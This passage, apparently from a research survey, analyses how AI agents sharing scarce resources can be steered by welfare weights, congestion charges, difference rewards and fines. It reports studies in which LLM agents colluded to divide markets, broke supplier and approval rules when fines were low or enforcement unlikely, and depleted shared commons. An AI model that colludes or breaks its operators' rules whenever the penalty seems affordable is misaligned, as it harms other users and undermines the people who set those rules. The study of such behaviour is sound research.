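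In the congestion model with five agents and a capacity of 20, each agent gets 4 if all five demand 4. If two demand 10 and three demand nothing, the total is still 20 and the average is still 4, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the worst-off agent's reward falls from 4 to 0, and Nash welfare falls from 1,024 to 0. Both the worst-off criterion and Nash welfare can depend too much on one person, however. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that a single person with a welfare of 0 makes both of them 0, however everyone else is doing. If one user's job can't be completed, neither criterion gives agents any reason to care about the other users.

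A hard capacity limit is simpler, since it only requires total demand to stay at or below C. It suits equipment that breaks when overloaded. But agents that request nothing also satisfy it, so it must be paired with a second goal, such as using as much of the capacity as possible.

Choosing among these criteria takes a value judgement, as *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes. If the operator doesn't choose, the model may do so instead. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), language models assigned work in a simulated community over many rounds. Limiting the length of a model's output, and so its reasoning, made the model favour efficiency over equality. Threats or temptations in the prompt made it share the work more equally but somewhat less efficiently.

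### Winners and overloads

The choice of measure can change what agents should do even when they are identical. Mori and Johnson show this for the bar problem with three agents and one unit of capacity. Staying out of an overload counts as a win in their game. If exactly one agent requests the unit, that agent wins. If two do, the agent that stayed out wins. If none or all three do, nobody wins. When each agent requests with probability *p*, the expected number of winners is therefore

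3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1/2. At that rate, the agents overload the resource half the time. The capacity-matching rule, with p = 1/3, overloads it 25.9% of the time but produces fewer winners.

| Probability of requesting | Rounds with overload | Rounds in which an agent gets the unit | Expected winners per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1/5 | 10.4% | 38.4% | 0.48 |
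| 1/3 | 25.9% | 44.4% | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 37.5% | 0.75 |

The best request probability is 0 for an operator who only wants to avoid overload and 1/3 for one who wants the unit used as often as possible. Maximising winners, which means requesting half the time, gives the worst result of the three for an actual service, because it counts a collision between two agents as a success for the agent that made no request. Agents that request only a fifth of the time use the unit slightly more often, with about a fifth as many overloads.

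A fairness criterion must specify a time span as well as a formula. With one unit and three agents, somebody always goes without, so the worst-off agent's outcome in a single round is 0 whatever the agents do. The criterion becomes useful over many rounds, because each agent would get the unit a third of the time if they took turns, but gets it only about 15% of the time under the capacity-matching rule. In Mori and Johnson's runs, besides the cautious agents that never got a unit, three others requested one in every round and still got none, because every round was overloaded. The minimum over the whole run is 0 for both groups, although they would need opposite remedies.

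### Socially-Weighted Alignment

Once the operator has chosen a measure of welfare, the agent has to weigh it against its own reward. Mumcu and Yilmaz propose an objective they call Socially-Weighted Alignment:

Uᵢ = (1 − λ) · Rᵢ + λ · W/n

Here Rᵢ is the agent's own reward, W/n is the average reward of all *n* agents, and λ is the social weight. At λ = 0 the objective is the agent's own reward, and at λ = 1 it is the average.

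In the congestion model, an agent that demands one more unit of an overloaded resource changes its own reward by 1 − β/n and total welfare by 1 − β. Its objective therefore changes by

(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n = (1 − β/n) − λ(1 − 1/n)

This is zero or negative, so that the agent no longer gains from demanding more, when λ is at least

λ* = (n − β)/(n − 1)

With five agents and β = 1.6, the threshold is 3.4/4 = 0.85. With more severe congestion, β = 3, the threshold falls to 0.5 because the agent's own share of the damage deters it more. The threshold rises with the number of agents, and at β = 1.6 it reaches 0.93 for ten agents and 0.994 for a hundred.

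At exactly λ*, an agent is indifferent to how much it adds to an overload. Above λ*, it prefers to cut its demand whenever the resource is overloaded. It still gains from every extra unit when total demand is below capacity, so total demand is exactly C at any equilibrium. Mumcu and Yilmaz describe this change as a phase transition between lasting congestion and stable use.

### The same condition in other units

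A threshold close to 1 seems to require agents in large groups to give up nearly all concern for their own users. But this is mostly because the formula uses an average, in which each person's share shrinks as the group grows. If W replaces W/n, an extra unit under overload changes the objective by

(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)

and the threshold becomes (n − β)/(β(n − 1)). With five agents and β = 1.6, that is 3.4/6.4, or about 0.53. As the group grows, it approaches 1/β, or 0.625.

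When the formula uses total welfare, the agent's own reward gets a weight of 1 − λ directly and another λ as part of the total, which adds up to 1, while every other agent's reward gets λ. The threshold is therefore the weight that each other agent needs relative to the agent itself. The averaged formula at λ = 0.85 gives the same relative weight, so the lower number for total welfare doesn't describe a more selfish agent.

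Agents can also use a reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share *s* of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. An extra unit under overload then benefits an agent only if s(1 − β/n) > (1 − s)β/n, which simplifies to *s* > β/n. The table compares the three versions for β = 1.6.

| | 5 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient weight on average welfare | 0.85 | 0.99 |
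| Smallest sufficient weight on total welfare | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Largest share of its reward an agent can keep | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Weight of each other agent relative to itself, in all three | 0.53 | 0.62 |

A social weight therefore means little until the designer specifies what it multiplies. If a designer applied the reportedly sufficient weight of 0.53 to average welfare, the agents would still overload the resource.

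The result is also older than its application to language models. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) worked out how much total welfare a designer has to add to each player's payoff before some social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium. They also proved how to convert between the versions with average and total welfare, and traced the average version to a 2008 paper by Chen and Kempe. For the public goods game with multiplier *c*, the amount to add is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1) times total welfare. With c = 1.6 and n = 5, that factor is 1.13, which their conversions turn into 0.85 for the average version and 0.53 for the total version. The numbers match because the two games have the same arithmetic.

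Trained agents seem to need relative weights of a similar size. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train seven small neural networks, not language models, to harvest apples. Apples grow back more slowly when few are left in a patch, and not at all if it is empty. When trained only on their own rewards, groups of up to four agents harvested well, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare.

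The researchers then made the seven agents exchange more and more of their rewards. The group's average score was 295 when each agent kept 33% and 540 when each kept 29%, and further sharing brought no improvement. An agent that keeps 29% gives each of the six others about 12%, so each counts 40% as much as the agent itself. In a second game, where somebody has to clean a river before apples will grow, the group did best when agents kept 25%, so that each of the others counted half as much as the agent itself. Full sharing did no better than partial sharing in either game, perhaps because a team reward makes credit assignment harder. These thresholds are rough, since the researchers trained only five groups per game and tested only certain values.

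Weighting all others equally can also make agents give up more reward than necessary. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) compares two three-player dilemmas in which players who share equally can each keep at most 3/5 of their reward. In the one where the players affect each other in a circle, they can keep 3/4 if each shares only with one specific neighbour. Similarly, an agent whose requests slow down one service could give extra weight to that service's users and none to users elsewhere.

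### Whose welfare counts?

Because W sums welfare over agents, a company that runs three of the five agents gets three fifths of the weight, and it can get more by starting more agents. Summing over users avoids this. Neither sum includes people without an agent in the system, such as human drivers or the owner of a small website that crawlers visit, though a delay may hurt them more. Adding up welfare also assumes that one user's gain is comparable with another's, an assumption *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* makes explicitly. But agents that work for different users have no common scale, and each user has a reason to exaggerate how urgent their job is.

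An agent's duty to its own user leaves more room for restraint than the threshold of 0.85 suggests. At the threshold, an agent in a group of five still counts its own user almost twice as much as any other person. In a very large group, the ratio is β, or 1.6 in this example. But in a group of fifty, the other 49 people together outweigh the agent's own user by about 30 to 1.

How restraint affects the user depends on what the other agents do. In the five-agent example with a maximum demand of 10, a loyal agent could accept a rule that binds everybody to 4, because its own user then gets 4 instead of 0.4. Suppose instead that only one agent has a social weight above the threshold. The other four still demand 40 together, so the resource is overloaded whatever the fifth agent does, and the fifth agent does best by its own objective when it cuts its demand to zero. Its user gets no service,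 still bears a share of the damage, and ends up at −6.4, while each of the other users gets 3.6. It's hard to see how an agent could do this loyally unless its user had agreed to it.

It matters to users whether agents actually transfer rewards to each other. Willis, Du and colleagues describe reward exchange as a contract that agents enter in advance. In a recording of their river game, one agent learned to clean full time and picked no apples, but it still earned a share of every apple the others picked. If the agents had only counted each other's rewards in their objectives, the cleaner's user would have received nothing. When everyone earns the same, the transfers cancel out, and users lose nothing by joining the contract.

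### What a high enough weight leaves unsolved

Above the threshold, any set of demands that adds up to the 20 available units is an equilibrium, including one where two agents take 10 each and three get nothing. None of the three can gain by asking for a unit, since that would cause an overload, which now counts against their own objectives. The weight has removed the incentive to overuse the resource, but the agents still have to agree on who gets what.

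Measuring group welfare by the worst-off agent's reward instead of the average makes the overload harder to escape here. Suppose all five agents demand 10 units and get a reward of 0.4 each. The first agent to cut its demand by one unit raises the others' rewards to 0.72 but lowers its own to −0.28, which makes it the worst-off. Its own reward and the group's measured welfare both fall, so no agent moves first, even if all of them care only about fairness. The same cut would raise total welfare.

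Concern for others can also stabilise bad arrangements when agents choose among several resources. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, studied agents that each send one whole job through a set of resources whose delays rise linearly. With selfish agents, total delay at the worst equilibrium can be 2.5 times the optimum. When agents care only about total delay, the worst case rises to 3 times the optimum. Such an agent rejects moves that would shorten its own delay but increase the total, so more arrangements are stable, including some bad ones that the agents could leave only by moving together.

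The best equilibrium improves with altruism. Its delay is at most twice the optimum for selfish agents and equals the optimum for fully altruistic ones. The worst equilibrium also improves when each agent picks just one server from the same list, with its bound falling from 4/3 of the optimum to the optimum itself. These bounds are for the most unfavourable networks, and typical ones may behave much better. A social weight seems safe when agents pick one of several identical services, but a designer shouldn't assume that more altruism always helps when agents route jobs through chains of services.

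The sharp threshold depends on damage that begins suddenly at C. Apt and Schäfer analyse a smoother commons, in which each bit of use makes the resource slightly worse for everyone. An agent that uses a fraction xᵢ of the resource gets a payoff of xᵢ(1 − X), where X is total use. Total welfare is highest at X = 1/2. Near that point, a small increase in use by one agent barely reduces total welfare but noticeably raises that agent's payoff. They prove that adding a finite multiple of total welfare to each agent's payoff, however large, cannot make the optimum an equilibrium.

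With five selfish agents, total use of the commons settles at 0.83 and welfare is 56% of the maximum. If agents weigh their own reward and total welfare equally, use falls to about 0.63 and welfare rises to 94%. A queue whose delays grow gradually is more like this commons than like the congestion model, so its welfare should improve steadily as λ rises, without a point at which the problem disappears.

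### Does the simulation test the threshold?

Mumcu and Yilmaz ran their simulation, with the same five agents and capacity of 20, for 20 steps on each of five small language models: Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. At β = 1.6, the agents overloaded the resource at low λ with all five models and became reliably stable only at high λ. Overload declined gradually with some models, but with others it stayed near its maximum until λ was close to 0.85. Welfare rose most over the range where overload fell. Mumcu and Yilmaz then repeated the test at β = 3 with Phi-3.5-mini alone. The agents overloaded the resource at every λ below 0.5 but not at 0.5 or above, as the theorem predicts.

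This support is weaker than it looks because the models only proposed demands, and code chose among them by score. A demand of *a* got a private score of a/x_max, where x_max is the largest demand allowed. Its group score was the predicted total welfare, divided by a reference value such as C and clipped to between 0 and 1. The code predicted welfare by assuming that each other agent would demand a running average of recent demands. The agent took the proposal with the highest weighted score, (1 − λ) times the private score plus λ times the group score.

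These scores imply a different threshold from the theorem's. If clipping plays no role and the reference value is C, an extra unit under overload adds (1 − λ)/x_max to the weighted score and subtracts λ(β − 1)/C. The agent stops gaining from it when λ is at least

C / (C + (β − 1) · x_max)

This formula omits the number of agents and includes the maximum demand, which the theorem doesn't use. It differs from the theorem because the private score leaves out the agent's own share of the damage and the code divides the two scores by different amounts.

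Mumcu and Yilmaz never give a number for x_max. For the formula to produce 0.85 at β = 1.6, x_max would have to be about 5.9. To produce 0.5 at β = 3, it would have to be 10. No single value fits both:

| Maximum demand | Implied threshold at β = 1.6 | Implied threshold at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Theorem | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the scores worked as described, something else must have affected the results. The models proposed only a few demands at a time, so the best demand may often not have been among them. Mumcu and Yilmaz also describe two optional adjustments, a safety margin below capacity and a penalty for moving away from it, and either could change when overload stops.

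Clipping negative welfare to 0 can also keep the agents in overload. Suppose x_max is 10, β is 3 and the code predicts that every other agent will demand 10. Predicted welfare is then negative even if the agent demands nothing, so every proposal gets a group score of 0. The agent picks the largest proposal at any λ below 1, and the overload continues. Whether the agents escape depends on the code's initial predictions of one another's demands.

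The experiment shows that a scoring rule with enough weight on welfare can stop five agents from overloading a resource without retraining. But it is weak evidence for the theorem, because the theorem's formula and the one implied by the scores both predict a lower threshold when β rises. Changing the number of agents while keeping capacity and maximum demand fixed would distinguish the two formulas. With ten agents at β = 1.6, the theorem's threshold rises to 0.93, while the threshold implied by the scores does not change.

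A test of language models themselves would give them the objective in words and let them choose their own demands. The models would also have to estimate the group's welfare, which the code estimated here by averaging past demands. Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that a noisy or delayed estimate could weaken the effect of λ, and an assistant on an anonymous interface may see little more than its own failed requests.

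## How can an agent be charged for the costs it puts on others?

A social weight changes an agent's objective, whereas the right charge makes even a selfish agent's most profitable choice the best one for the group.

An agent can be charged for the costs it puts on others through a Pigouvian tax, a remedy Pigou described in 1920. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models firms that automate jobs, gives the standard definition of the tax as a charge on each unit equal to the cost that one more unit brings to others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that Pigou did not call this cost an externality, but he described the gap between private and social cost that the word now refers to.

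### Charging for an overload

In the five-agent congestion model with β = 1.6, an extra unit of demand during an overload makes the agent 0.68 better off but costs the other four 0.32 each, or 1.28 together. If the operator charges 1.28 for the unit, the agent's reward changes by

0.68 − 1.28 = −0.6

which is also the change in the group's total reward.

A smaller charge is enough to stop the overload. At a charge of 0.68 the agent no longer gains from the extra unit, and at any higher charge it prefers to cut back. The operator can therefore underestimate the damage considerably and still prevent the overload. If the true β is 1.6 but the operator estimates it at 0.9, the operator would charge four fifths of 0.9, or 0.72, which is still enough.

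A charge below 0.68 does not reduce demand in this model. At 0.5, an agent still gains 0.18 from each extra unit after paying the charge, so it demands the maximum. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result for a population whose behaviour and environment affect each other. When resources are abundant and the fine is smaller than what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, everyone ends up defecting and the resource runs out.

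The operator also has to avoid charging for harmless use. If it charged 1.28 for every unit, whether or not the resource was busy, an agent would pay more than the 1 it gains, so the agents would demand nothing. A flat charge works here only if it is between 0.68 and 1.

These charges can remove the incentive to overuse the resource, as a high social weight can, but they don't determine how much of the capacity each agent gets.

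### A toll on the narrow road

In the best arrangement for the two-road example, half the drivers use the narrow road, and the journey on it takes half an hour. One more driver on that road would add half an hour in total to the other drivers' journeys, so the right toll is worth half an hour of a driver's time. The journey and the toll together are then equivalent to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 hour, the same as the wide road, so drivers settle into an even split between the two roads.

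The drivers are no better off until somebody returns the toll money. Those on the narrow road save half an hour but pay tolls worth the same amount, while those on the wide road still take an hour. The whole benefit, worth an average of 15 minutes per driver, is in the toll revenue. *The AI Layoff Trap* proves a similar result for the firms in its model, which reach the highest joint profit only if the government returns the tax revenue in lump sums.

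A refund can weaken the charge if it depends on how much an agent paid. When five agents split the revenue equally, each gets back a fifth of its own payment, so the charge in the congestion model has to be at least 0.85 instead of 0.68. This effect is negligible in large groups.

Small errors in the toll cost little. If the toll is worth τ hours, a share 1 − τ of the drivers take the narrow road, and the average trip takes

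1 − τ + τ²

hours. A toll of a quarter of an hour, half the correct amount, brings the average down to about 49 minutes and so achieves three quarters of the possible saving. In the congestion model, half the correct charge would be 0.64 and would achieve nothing. A rough estimate of harm is therefore more useful for a queue that slows down gradually than for a resource with a sharp limit.

### The difference reward

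Designers of learning agents arrived at a similar charge from another direction. Around 2000, the researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed rewarding each agent with system welfare with its action minus system welfare without it:

Dᵢ = W(a) − W(a₋ᵢ)

Here *a* is the list of everyone's actions, and a₋ᵢ is the same list with agent *i*'s action removed. Suppose welfare is the sum of payoffs and an absent agent gets nothing. Then, with both sums running over every agent *j* other than *i*,

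Dᵢ = Rᵢ(a) + Σⱼ Rⱼ(a) − Σⱼ Rⱼ(a₋ᵢ)

Dᵢ = Rᵢ(a) − Σⱼ [Rⱼ(a₋ᵢ) − Rⱼ(a)]

The term in brackets is what agent *j* loses because agent *i* acted. Agent *i*'s difference reward is therefore its own payoff minus the net harm it does to others. This is the amount a selfish agent would keep after paying for that harm.

Agent *i* can't influence W(a₋ᵢ), so any action that raises its difference reward raises system welfare by the same amount. A shared team reward has this property too, but the other agents' contributions add noise to it. If the contributions are independent, subtracting W(a₋ᵢ) removes that noise, and the agent can learn from far fewer attempts.

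Braess's network shows how the difference reward changes a decision. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (2025) uses a version that Tumer and Wolpert published in 1999, in which six data packets replace the traffic. With three packets on each original route, switching one to the new link cuts its delay from 83 minutes to 81, so a router that minimises its own packet's delay will switch. But the switch delays three other packets by 10 minutes each and saves two others a minute each.

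| | Packet stays | Packet switches |
|---|---|---|
| Its own delay | 83 | 81 |
| Total delay of all six packets | 498 | 524 |
| Total delay of the other five without it | 393 | 393 |
| Difference reward | −105 | −131 |

With the difference reward, the packet stays where it is.

The hard part is estimating W(a₋ᵢ), because nobody observes what would have happened without the agent. An operator who knows how a queue works can simulate it with one job removed, but simulating a network of services, where a delay in one place causes retries in another, would require a much less certain model.

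The difference reward can also fail to charge agents for harm they cause together. Suppose four agents share two units, each served request is worth 1, and nobody is served in an overload. If three agents make requests, removing any one of them would let the other two be served, so each has a difference reward of −2. If all four make requests, the overload is larger, but removing one agent still leaves too many requests and welfare stays at 0. Every agent's difference reward is then 0, so none has a reason to withdraw.

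### Prices that follow demand

An operator can also find a charge without estimating harm, by adjusting a price until demand fits capacity. Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan worked out the mathematics for communication networks in 1998. Suppose agent *i* gets a benefit Uᵢ(xᵢ) from using xᵢ units, and the operator wants to maximise the sum of these benefits while keeping total use X within C. The shadow price μ is how much the maximum sum would rise with one more unit of capacity. If capacity is plentiful, μ is zero.

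The operator doesn't need to know anybody's benefits to find this price:

1. The operator announces a price μ per unit.
2. Each agent chooses the xᵢ that maximises Uᵢ(xᵢ) − μxᵢ.
3. The operator adds up the demands and changes the price by η(X − C), where η is the step size, but never lets it fall below zero.
4. The agents respond to the new price, and the steps repeat until the price stops changing.

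The price rises when demand exceeds capacity and falls when there is capacity to spare. Each agent responds only to the price, so it needs no information about the other agents or about C.

Suppose an agent's benefit is wᵢ · log xᵢ, where a larger wᵢ means a more valuable job. At price μ, its best choice is xᵢ = wᵢ/μ. If one agent has a *w* of 8, four others each have a *w* of 3, and capacity is 20, the price settles at 1. The first agent gets 8 units and the others get 3 each. Unlike a penalty for overload, this price determines how much each agent gets, because the agents want different amounts.

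The price settles only if the step size η is small enough. With η = 0.02 and a starting price of 0.5, total demand begins at 40, falls to about 22 after one adjustment, and then approaches 20. With η = 0.15, a price that starts at 0.9 jumps to 1.23, then 0.67, then 2.17, and demand swings between about 9 and 30. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026), agents bid for computing capacity in a simulated market that also uses a step of 0.15, but divided by each node's capacity. In the example above, that would be η = 0.0075, which is stable. The simulated market adjusts its prices 15 times per round, which in the example would close more than 90% of the gap between a starting price of 0.9 and the equilibrium price.

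Even a carefully set price can fail when agents are identical. In the congestion model, every unit is worth 1 to every agent. Agents that look only at the price would each demand the maximum of 10 units at a price of 0.99 and none at 1.01, so total demand would jump between 50 and 0. At a price of exactly 1, they would be indifferent, and the price would not determine how to divide the 20 units. Copies of one model with similar jobs could come close to this case.

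Prices also favour whoever has more money. The agent with a *w* of 8 may have an urgent job, or its user may be rich, and the operator can't tell which. But paying for priority discourages users from exaggerating how urgent their jobs are. An operator could give everyone the same number of credits, so users who spend them on one job have fewer left for the next. This makes budgets equal, but it ignores differences in how much work people need to do.

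*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the principle of charging each job for its own service cost plus the delay it adds for others. Commercial AI services already use a cruder version. OpenAI gives a 50% discount on batch jobs that can wait up to 24 hours, and Anthropic and Google sell guaranteed throughput at a premium. A fixed discount moves flexible work out of the queue for immediate service, but it doesn't rise when that queue is unusually long.

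There is some evidence that automated systems respond to such prices. *MeterRouter* (2026) trains a router that chooses which language model each agent in a team will use. After training with three prices for one model, gpt-oss-120b, the router picked it for the first agent in 92% of queries at a tenth of the normal price, 23% at the normal price and none at ten times the price. Accuracy fell as the price rose, from 75.0% to 68.2% and then 67.1%. These prices were for the router's own use of a model, not for harm to others. The router had also been trained on all three prices, whereas a language model given a price for the first time has to work out how to respond.

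### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in AI safety have studied a related problem, in which an agent damages something that its reward doesn't cover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. The paper therefore discusses penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the agent a limited budget of impact.

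A general penalty needs a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state of the world, the agent may also be penalized for changes it had no part in. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues (2020) instead reward the agent for leaving other tasks possible after it finishes its own. This reward alone could give the agent a reason to interfere, for example by stopping a person from using something up. They therefore compare the tasks that remain possible with those that would have remained possible under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, so the agent gets no credit for saving a task that would have become impossible anyway. The difference reward uses a similar comparison.

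But these future tasks are the agent's own. An agent that walks off with the only key to a workshop can still do every task that needs the key, although nobody else can. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore gave the agent a reward that includes other agents' returns:

r = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂

where r₁ is the agent's own reward, r₂ is the other agent's, and the α's set how much each counts. They tested it in a small grid world where two agents each had to build a box and shared one key. One agent learned by trial and error while the other followed fixed rules.

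| Weight on the other agent (α₂), with α₁ = 1 | Learning agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the learning agent gave the other agent's points a weight near zero, it left with the key. Returning the key lost the learning agent 1 point and saved the other agent 90, so a weight just above 1/90 was enough to make it return the key. With a weight above 1, the learning agent also let the other agent go first, which moved 8 points from itself to the other agent without changing the total.

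One of their variants is closer to a charge, because it deducts reward when the agent leaves others worse off than at the start but adds none when it leaves them better off. The penalty applies when the agent finishes, so the agent may be able to postpone it by never finishing. A version that counts harm only at the end would also miss most congestion, since a delay the agent caused an hour earlier may not show up in the final state. The version in the table avoids this by counting the other agent's reward at every step.

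Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that they had not worked out how an agent would learn what others value. Amodei and colleagues, whom they quote, pointed out that side effects are only a proxy for negative externalities, and that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. This applies to charges too, because a penalty for all change would also discourage useful changes.

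### Fines in simulated markets

Few studies have directly tested charges on language-model agents, and most of those test fines for breaking a rule, without trying to match the fine to the harm. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods. They could raise their profits by dividing the market, each specialising in one good. In one condition nothing discouraged this, in another the prompt forbade it, and in a third a program watched the market and punished signs of it. Fines began at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200.

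| | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% |

Each figure comes from 90 runs with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone or in pairs, and penalties reduced average collusion in all six combinations. Besides fining firms, the program issued warnings, suspended firms 12 times, gave credits for good behaviour and told each firm its status every round. Enforcement worked much better than a ban in the prompt in this experiment, but the results don't show how much of the difference came from the fines.

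*Position* (2026), a paper on collusion among reasoning agents, found that fines had almost no effect. Two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for 300 rounds, and a third copy, the "Warden", could fine them. On a scale where 0 is the profit under full competition and 1 is a monopoly's profit, collusion averaged 0.44 without the Warden and 0.39 with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

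The size of the fines may explain much of the contrast. The Warden generally took a few percent of profits, while the firms without a Warden earned about 23% more than they would have under competition. A firm could pay and still come out ahead. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

p · S ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the chance that a violation leads to a sanction, S is what the sanction costs the firm, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra 100 and the firm gets caught half the time, the sanction has to cost at least 200. The two studies also used different games and models, so they don't isolate the effect of the fine's size.

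A substantial fine doesn't stop every model from breaking the rules. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, fines agents that trade without the required approvals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations, but MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 and paid $51,750 in fines, or about $2,280 per violation. Without a comparison that had no fines, we can't tell from these figures whether the fines deterred any of the models.

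### When a fine looks like permission

A low fine can make behaviour worse than no fine. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant under an environmental rule that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt added that violators faced a $2,400 fine but were unlikely to be caught, it chose a certified supplier only 34% of the time. When violators were likely to be caught and fined $7,200, it again chose a certified supplier every time.

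Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a 2000 study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late more often after a daycare centre introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as payment for permission to be late. But the prompt with the small fine also included a statement that a violation would probably go unpunished. That expectation could explain the drop without any change in how the model interpreted the rule. Grok 4.1 Fast's behaviour suggests that expected enforcement matters a great deal. With a softer statement of the rule and the small fine, its compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt added that another company had been fined.

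The effect was also far from universal. With the rule stated as a requirement, five of the 12 models stayed at 100% when the small fine appeared, and only three fell by more than 20 percentage points. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials. The fines were only mentioned in the prompt, and nobody deducted them.

Agents can safely treat a charge as permission to use a shared resource if the charge covers the full harm to others. An agent that willingly pays 1.28 for a unit that costs others 1.28 has a use for it worth more than the damage. A charge that is too low is dangerous because agents that would have obeyed a plain limit may pay a little and exceed it.

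### Taxes on shared resources

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a Pigouvian tax on a commons. It simulates nine farming households along a river for 100 years. When households upstream irrigated too many fields, those downstream ran short of water and fish. The poorest household ended at −246 without a tax and at 4,042 with a tax that rose with the amount of irrigation. When language models played the farmers and were prompted to be altruistic, the poorest household ended between −668 and −3,122.

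Shi and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough. Their results are weaker evidence for taxes over prompts than they appear, because a mathematical solver, not a language model, made the farmers' choices in the taxed runs. Even without the tax, the poorest household did better under the solver than in any language-model run, so part of the gap comes from using the solver. Nobody told the language models about a tax, so the study doesn't show how they would have responded to one.

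A tax's target matters as much as its size. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulated a flat tax on all transactions. Raising it from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72, while the score for harmful interactions rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. A flat tax gives agents no reason to prefer harmless transactions. The equivalent mistake for a rate-limited interface would be to charge the same for a request at a quiet hour as for a retry during an overload. A charge based on harm would also differ between agents. Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest assigning more responsibility to an agent that can write to a shared database than to one that can only read it.

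Enforcement has its own costs. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) subtracts an institution's spending from the population's total payoff and finds that the incentives that produce the most cooperation generally don't produce the most welfare. In some cases, welfare is highest when the institution offers no incentives.

Letting the agents punish each other would save the operator this work, but they may punish the wrong ones. When Teo let Qwen 2.5 agents pay to punish other players in the public goods game, cooperation did not rise at any model size. The agents often chose the wrong targets from the first round, when there were no earlier punishments to retaliate against. But the larger model that Zarov and colleagues trained on team rewards contributed almost everything when players could punish each other, so newer or differently trained models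 may not have this problem.

There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) covers a platform that introduced a progressive tax on its agents but changed other rules two days later, too soon to separate the effects. Other simulations include taxes or tolls for different purposes. *LLM Economist* (2025) designs income taxes for simulated workers, and *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) keeps tolls fixed and studies the effect of opening another toll road. A direct test would have language-model agents share a service, charge each agent for the delay it causes the others, and compare the results with those from the same service when it is free.

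## Does telling agents about capacity and crowding help?

To charge for harm, somebody has to measure use and collect the payment. Adding a sentence to a prompt is much cheaper. Capacity-aware prompts come in four kinds, and for a rate-limited interface with 60 users they might look like this:

| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact about limits | The interface can serve 100 requests a second. |
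| Report of current load | It received 130 requests in the last second. |
| Forecast of what others will do | Most other users will probably retry at once. |
| Universalisation, a request to consider what happens if everyone acts alike | If every user sends two requests a second, the interface will overload. |

In principle, agents that know the limits can follow the capacity-matching rule. But Mori and Johnson found no group among their 154 agents whose behavior matched the rule, although the agents knew both N and C. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested agents that knew the state of their energy reserve, and those agents still drained it when regrowth fell short.

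### What if everybody did that?

The agents in GovSim had all the facts too. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a model catch fish in a lake that could hold up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent decided how much to catch, then saw what each of the others had caught and could discuss it with them. The fish left in the lake doubled, up to the limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remained, the stock collapsed for good. The prompt included the limit, the doubling, and an instruction for each agent to earn as much as it could over many months.

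Two other tasks used the same arithmetic with different stories, one about shepherds grazing sheep on a shared pasture and the other about factory owners polluting a shared river.

Because the stock doubles, the group can take half of it each month without shrinking it. When the lake is full, that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Most models took far more and emptied the lake in the first month. Each model had 15 runs across the three tasks. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full 12 months in eight of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4-turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. The other models never did. When asked on their own how much to take, models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their choices.

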